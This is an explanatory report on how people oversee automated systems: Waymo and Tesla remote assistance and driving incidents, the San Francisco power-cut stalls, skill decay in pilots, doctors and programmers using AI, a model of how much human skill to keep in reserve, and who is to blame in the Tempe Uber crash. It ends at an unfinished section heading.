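The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

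The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus. There was no crash.

The person's error was giving the wrong answer, which the NTSB has not explained. A poor view, an outdated image or haste could each have caused it. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which might encourage haste. It already trains them on replays of recorded events, and could measure how often they get such questions wrong on an ordinary day by adding some of those replays, unannounced, to the live queue.

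The software correctly stopped and sent the right question to a remote agent, but it then failed by relying on a single answer. Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, yet this car followed it. Wrongly passing a stop arm could kill a child, which is far worse than losing a minute by waiting needlessly. A safer design would make the car wait until the arms fold away, or require a second agent to agree before it moves.

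Waymo's earlier school-bus violations had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes them to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. Some cars stopped for a bus, but the software then classified them as blocking it and moved them on to clear the road. The report's explanation does not involve any agent's answer. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

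On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had stopped the school bus violations, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

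In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but police can only issue a citation if someone notices and reports the violation. NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside the company can say how many began with a remote agent's wrong answer. The cause matters for the remedy because new software cannot correct an agent's mistake unless it also changes how much the car relies on the agent.

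### Crashes under remote driving

For about a year, Tesla redacted the descriptions in its federal crash reports. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to redact every description, and it stopped in May 2026. The unredacted descriptions show that some crashes happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes under remote control in Austin, both with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. In July 2025 a remote driver took a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and the monitor reported minor injuries. In January 2026 another drove into a construction barricade. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* puts both crashes at about 8 to 9 mph. A third car hit a pole or tree in Houston at 2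 mph, Electrek reports. One of Tesla's filings that summer, number 13781-15395, formally classifies a crash as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

Motorhead, the critic who tallied Tesla's crashes, counts five that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. Two of them can be identified only from the description, because Tesla did not list a remote operator in the driver field. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took over.

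The harm was small, largely because of the 10 mph limit. But the five crashes are about 12% of the 43 that Motorhead counts for Tesla's robotaxis, and remote driving must account for far less than 12% of their mileage if Tesla uses it only as a last resort. Remote driving is therefore probably much more dangerous per mile than the software. Some of that extra danger may be unavoidable, since people take over only where the software has already failed. Tesla has not disclosed how many times its staff have driven a car remotely without hitting anything, so the risk of a single attempt is unknown.

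Remote driving of this kind passes half of the test for unsupervised operation. A slow response only delays the trip because the car is already stationary, but a mistake can cause a crash.

Motorhead counted more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox that describe no remote driver at the controls. This is expected, since neither company drives its cars remotely. It doesn't show that their remote advice is harmless, because the software would still have been driving if a car crashed after following bad advice. When Markey asked companies about any crashes or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to, Motional replied that it had none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential.

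### How many agents a fleet needs

Whether the 70 or so agents that Waymo had on duty in February 2026 were enough for its 3,000 cars depends on how often the cars ask and how long each request takes. Waymo publishes neither figure, so the rates in this example are assumptions:

agents busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If each car in a fleet of 3,000 requests help once every two hours and each request takes one minute, the fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour and keeps 25 agents busy (3,000 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 60).

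Twenty-five agents would not be enough in practice, because requests bunch together by chance and an agent can't make up later for an idle minute. According to the standard formula for call centres, which assumes that calls arrive at random, about a quarter of requests would have to wait if there were 30 agents, for 12 seconds on average. With 35 agents, about one in 25 would wait, and with 70, hardly any would.

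If demand tripled, Waymo would need 75 agents, five more than the 70 on duty. The queue would grow by five requests a minute, so after an hour 300 cars would be waiting and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an agent. The agents can probably handle less demand than these figures suggest, because the 70 include the team that handles collisions and each agent is allowed to answer only the kinds of question that Waymo has certified them for.

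The fleet has also grown. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles by the end of November 2026, when it recalled all of them for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal has also carried reports of a plan for 20,000. At the same assumed rates, the numbers would be:

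| Fleet | Agents busy normally | Agents needed if demand triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cars | 25 | 75 |
| 4,488 cars | 37 | 112 |
| 20,000 cars | 167 | 500 |

Waymo says that its cars ask less often per mile as the software improves, so its real needs should grow more slowly than this.

Hiring more agents shortens the queue but does not make their answers more accurate. At 1,500 requests an hour around the clock, agents who were wrong once in 1,000 answers would make 36 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, but the software has to catch the few that could do harm.

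### The San Francisco power cut

Ordinary bunching of help requests is easy to staff for because the cars' problems are unrelated. But on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars had the same problem within a few hours.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo adopted these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday.

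In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems until about 5 pm, when requests for remote help rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

At the assumed rates, it would not take much to cause this. If 18 agents were busy with the 2,171 cars outside the blackout in a fleet of 3,000, 52 would be left for the 829 cars inside it. All 52 would be occupied if each of those cars sent one question every 16 minutes, and a car in a city centre can pass several traffic lights in that time.

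The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The car later drove on by itself in over 96% of them, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers. But a car that eventually drives on may already have held up an emergency vehicle.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Agency staff identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.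 The city acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Stalled cars create work for both the hotline and remote assistance, so both were overloaded at the same time. Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests had caused the delays on both, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Firefighters and police moved some cars themselves, and the city's emergency director complained that they had become "a default roadside assistance", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

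Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the cars handled dark junctions thousands of times. But the software's designers also made the cars wait for an answer, without allowing for hundreds of them requesting help at once. Waiting is cautious for one car at one junction, but many waiting cars can block a street that an ambulance needs.

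Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is more promising than hiring enough agents for the worst day, because they would have little to do the rest of the year. Zoox says it can cut the number of robotaxis available when its agents are overloaded, which works if the company acts early. Most of the incidents reported in San Francisco came in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service, when the cars were still on the streets.

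Remote driving might have cleared some of the blocked streets, although each car would have needed an agent for longer than answering a simple question takes. The cars were also blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents help each car separately.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to publish where and for how long cars stop. Waymo released its totals voluntarily but treats the detailed records as confidential. The city has a strong case for seeing them, because it cannot plan ambulance routes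 around stalled cars without knowing where they tend to stall.

A regulator could also ask for a limit on how long a car waits for an agent to answer. Waymo's cars are supposed to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to an agent. In San Francisco, many cars were still connected but got no answer, so they stayed where they were. If the software treated a long wait as a lost connection, the car would start looking for a place to park while the street was still clear enough to get there.

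## Keeping the skills that a takeover needs

Remote agents at least get regular practice, because the cars keep sending them questions. Someone who backs up a machine that rarely fails gets very little practice and may have to do the whole job by hand after years of mostly watching.

A person who has to take over from an automated system can fail for several reasons. A pilot who once flew by hand every day may have lost some of that skill, which is called skill decay. A programmer who has always had software to write the code may never have learned to find a fault in it. A pilot in full practice may still be out of the loop, unsure where the aircraft is because a computer has been flying it. Better displays and earlier warnings help someone who has lost track, but a skill that has faded or was never learned takes practice or teaching. An accident can involve more than one of these problems,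 as Air France 447 did.

### What pilots forget

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but they became much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the steps and picturing where the aircraft was. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave most of the work to automation.

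Researchers put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Only two said they ever practised with all the aids off, yet the group mostly steered well. On the approach to landing, their results without automation were not significantly worse than with it. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. Pilots steering by hand to the computer's cues missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

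Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill they had all learned in training but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune and set the equipment, but they lost their place in the procedure. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

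The researchers also introduced three faults with the instrument-fault warnings switched off. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not work out what. When an altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When the airspeed readings failed, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 flew on until they set off the stall warning. Most then lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

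Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Following the computer's work closely may therefore help preserve the skill, but the experiment had only 16 pilots, and the link could have other causes. The pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so the experiment cannot prove that they had once done better.

Researchers who measure hand-flying more finely do find that it suffers from lack of practice. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew basic manoeuvres without automation. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct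 path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or the time since flight school did.

This conflicts less with the 747 study than it seems, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann scored the average deviation, which can reveal rustiness in a pilot who is still safe. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in other ways, since nobody assigned them to their fleets at random. Still, total hours are probably the wrong measure for an airline to use when choosing its most reliable pilots.

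Supervisors can also forget how the automation works. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for six to 12 months and eight who had been away for one to two years. Knowledge of what the autopilot and flight computer do, and how they interact, seemed to fade more than other kinds of knowledge. The abilities to gather information, combine it and make estimates seemed more fragile than the abilities to plan or communicate. A person needs these more fragile abilities in the first minute of a takeover, to find out what the machine has been doing. However, the groups were small, and time away did not explain all the differences.

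### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors' unaided work changed once they had become used to this help.

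Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

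Critics replied in the same journal, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their objections. The study compared different patients before and after, it covered few doctors, and nobody recorded how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced growths did not change.

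The missing inspection times are a more serious problem because the clinics had become much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors in a hurry would find fewer adenomas whether or not they had lost any skill. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, or to a change in the clinics or their patients.

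Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. These doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, more days without AI would not help much, because the clinics already had them.

A Norwegian trial tested whether any such effect lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

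| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the software than before getting it. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary.

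The Norwegian result does not prove that AI is harmless. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range allows a fall of up to about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were improving anyway, which could hide a loss, and some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, though learning over that time could also have masked a loss of skill.

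*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. This evidence and the Norwegian trial are a fair reason to check how well doctors who use AI work without it, but they are only weak evidence that experienced doctors lose their ability permanently.

### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

Beginners face a different risk, since they may finish their work without learning how to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 software developers, most of them junior. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

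The AI group averaged 50%, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person most needs when checking machine-written code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives the size of each group:

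| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
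| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, but finished almost as quickly as those who delegated everything.

These groups are very small, and the developers chose how to work, so the people who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would remember a month later. Anthropic, which supported the research, sells coding agents and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. It expects agents that do more of the work to have a larger effect than the chat assistant in the experiment.

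Other experiments had similar results when the AI supplied answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading exercises. After ten to 15 minutes with AI help, those who lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that the harm was concentrated among participants who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But it also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those who had practised with an assistant scored higher on a supervised test taken without it. Most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

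The design of an AI assistant can limit the harm to beginners' skills, so a workplace need not rely on each beginner's good habits. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Unrestricted AI improved pupils' practice scores but lowered their later unaided scores, and a version that guided them towards the answer removed most of the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback prompting them to think about when to hand a question to the AI had unaided scores close to those of people without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it was cheap, and those who asked did worse once the help ended.

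*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised detection while it was on. Nobody yet knows whether doctors who use AI throughout their training become competent without it. The aviation evidence is a reason for caution, because the hand skills that lasted well were ones pilots had first learned thoroughly without automation.

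### How a better checker can weaken its backup

Even an organisation that understands all this may let its people's skills decline, because those skills are worth less to it when the machine is good. Gan and Gan model this decision. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the checker sometimes fails. Human skill fades each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation chooses the spending that minimises the total cost of maintaining skills and missing errors.

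They compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has had a long spell without a failure, and then the checker stops working. These are simulated figures, not measurements from any workplace:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
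| Middling | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches almost every error until the checker fails, and then catches about one in five. Retraining starts immediately and closes most of the gap, but errors get through in the meantime.

The model's formula shows why the organisation lets this happen. If it kept its people as skilled as those who work with the weakest checker, it would catch about 99.9% of errors on a normal day instead of 99.3%, which is too small a gain to justify the practice. The same skill would make a large difference only when the checker failed, raising detection from 21.5% to 75.0%.

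The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of the errors, and by their own measure they choose well. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. But during failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. An organisation that wants to limit missed errors during failures therefore has to set a separate minimum for unaided detection. In the simulation, a minimum of 50% would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker and nothing to those of the other two, which already meet it.

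The result depends on people and the checker doing much the same job. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, for example by raising questions that only an expert can answer, which would give an organisation more reason to keep its experts in practice. The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, so the averages would understate the damage from a software update that broke the checker and introduced new faults at the same time.

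### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining people after the checker fails takes time, and their existing skill may go on fading until the training takes effect. An organisation therefore needs more skill at the start than the work itself requires. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps four periods after the failure. If the work requires a skill of 1, the figures are:

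| Time since the checker failed | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |

A team that starts with exactly enough skill falls short after one period. To have enough at the last decision before the training helps, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372 times the need. In general:

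starting skill = skill needed ÷ (share kept each period)^(periods until training helps − 1)

Skill here means the square of the sensitivity score, d', minus what an untrained person would achieve. Suppose a team must always catch at least half of the errors, with false alarms on 5% of clean cases. Given the model's figure for untrained people, the team would have to catch about 60% of the errors on the day the checker failed.

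The reserve depends heavily on how soon training helps and how fast skill fades. If training helped after two periods instead of four, the team would need only 1.11 times the required skill. If training still took four periods but the team lost 20% of its skill each period instead of 10%, it would need 1.95 times as much. The 10% in the example is hypothetical, so an organisation would have to estimate its own rate by testing people repeatedly. It can hold less in reserve if trained people are already due to arrive, or if doing the work by hand during the failure keeps everyone in practice.

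An easier measure is to accept more false alarms during a failure. Letting reviewers flag 20% of clean cases instead of 5% would raise detection in the worst-prepared organisation from 21.5% to 50.6%. Someone has to deal with the extra false alarms, so this suits a short failure better than a long one.

### Practice rules

Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. Under American rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

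The reactor rules are the better model because they combine practice, a test and a supervised return. The airline rule, which is only one of the training requirements for airlines, ensures that pilots have recently handled the aircraft near the ground. But a pilot could meet it without ever navigating by hand or diagnosing a failed instrument, the skills that the 747 pilots had trouble with.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing a rise in manual handling errors, urged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight. The agency also had limited means of finding out how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether its advice had worked.

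Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid manual flying because they do not want to set off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. If an airline asks pilots to practise but treats every untidy approach as a possible offence, they will practise little. The airline could agree beforehand which deviations count as normal in practice flights, and reserve those flights for good weather and quiet airspace.

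### Simulators, tests and rotation

A simulator lets people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in real work. It is especially useful for thinking skills, and Casner and colleagues suggest that a program on an ordinary computer may be enough for some of them. But the exercises have to vary. The 747 pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the faults than those who did not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Halldale's survey also found simulator training insufficient alone.

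Practising without automation in real work carries a risk that simulator practice avoids. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If a hospital switched the software off to keep them in practice, they might miss polyps. The software did not measurably help experienced doctors, so they would miss few or no extra polyps on days without it.

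Testing people without the machine is the only direct way to find out whether these measures are preserving their skills. A test can be short, but it has to cover the abilities that fade. It cannot reliably detect a slight decline, so pooling the results of many reviewers, or waiting longer between tests, is better than acting on one person's slightly lower score.

Rotation moves people to places where the work still provides practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul pilots fly short routes as well, or move between the two more often. This gives them more real landings without adding any flights. Rotation works only while such places exist. A software company whose agents write all the code has no equivalent of a short-haul route, so it would have to reserve some real work for people or create exercises.

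For most organisations, the sensible combination is probably regular simulator practice in diagnosis, some unaided work where it does no harm, and a test to show who needs more of either. Beginners also need a period of doing the job themselves, because later practice cannot maintain a skill they never had. During that period, their assistant should explain and give hints but not supply the answer.

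### When to let a skill go

Not every skill is worth this effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they did not cause a general loss of ability, and people have given up many skills without regret. The radio-beacon navigation that the 747 pilots had trouble with may be another skill to give up, if an airliner has enough other ways to find its position. But pilots still need to be able to work out which of several instruments is wrong, because any aircraft can develop a fault.

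Gan and Gan describe when the human reserve can be small or even zero. A second checker may be good enough if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. The organisation may be able to delay the decision, suspend the service, or bring in outside experts before anything serious happens. A software team whose automated checker fails can hold back its releases until the checker works again. But it has to enforce that pause, because code can often be built and released without being checked.

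An aircraft in flight cannot be paused, and neither can many emergencies in hospitals and power plants. The crew or staff must stay able to take over for as long as the plan relies on them. So must a driver who may have to take over at motorway speed, unless the car can always stop somewhere safe by itself.

Letting a skill go is also harder to reverse than it looks. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies here, because once the people who did the job by hand retire, nobody is left to teach the others. Retraining then takes longer, which increases the reserve that the organisation should have kept. Before the organisation stops practising the skill, it should therefore try a day without the machine to see whether the planned alternative works. If the alternative works, the organisation can drop the skill and take the person out of its emergency plan.

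## Assigning responsibility before and after the supervisor leaves

It would be unfair to blame supervisors for an emergency after removing them from the emergency plan. Blame is harder to assign while a supervisor is still part of the plan. The supervisor was watching the system, or was supposed to be, and is usually the easiest person to identify after an accident.

Blaming a supervisor is fair only if that person could have prevented the harm. This requires information about what was going wrong and the time, ability and authority to act on it. The standard depends on the consequences of the blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some kinds of civil liability require only simple causal control over events. Someone may therefore owe compensation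 for an accident without deserving punishment.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account.

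The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber also had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so would avoid the crash altogether. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph without emergency braking.

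Uber was relying on Vasquez to deal with such a situation. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Vasquez met most of the conditions for fair blame. Streetlights lit the road, nothing blocked her view, Uber had trained her on the system, and she could brake or steer at any time. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

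Her ability to keep watching is more debatable. The investigators found no sign that she was tired or impaired, but she had to monitor alone a car that usually drove well, on a route that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. They called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Complacency explains why her attention might drift, but it does not excuse starting a video, so she deserves some of the blame.

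Uber meets the same conditions more fully. It knew that people crossed mid-block, because its training covered such crossings and its drivers reported them. It had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radar. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second employee from each car. Cameras filmed the remaining drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber had months to correct all of this and full authority to do so.

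The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, so this is not a ranking of guilt, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It addressed all its recommendations to organisations, which could change how they ran or regulated such tests.

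Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone. They also said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone with an Uber messaging program. If so, she was distracted by a program her employer had given her, but she was still not watching the road.

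A plea to a lesser offence seems reasonable for someone who was partly at fault. But the overall outcome was lopsided, because the company that had removed the other safeguards faced no criminal charge.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

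One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much cooling water in the system, when it was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. For weeks, managers had also tolerated a blockage that helped start the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor "except for human failures".

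Her discussion of Air France 447 shows how rules can produce the same result. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If it does so and the pilots cannot make sense of what they are taking over, the failure counts as theirs alone under the certification standard.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the software. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a publicised accident. The Tempe crash fits that pattern, since the police chief suggested within days that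 Uber was probably not at fault, and the investigators did not describe the software failures until two months later.

Elish was writing about how the public perceives blame, and her concept does not measure how much blame an operator deserves. In Tempe, Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were acting on false readings. She deserved some of the blame she received, but the rest belonged to others. The public may not make that distinction. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research by Beckers and others on people's tendency to blame the drivers of partly automated cars even when they could have done little to prevent a crash.

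### Is there a responsibility gap?

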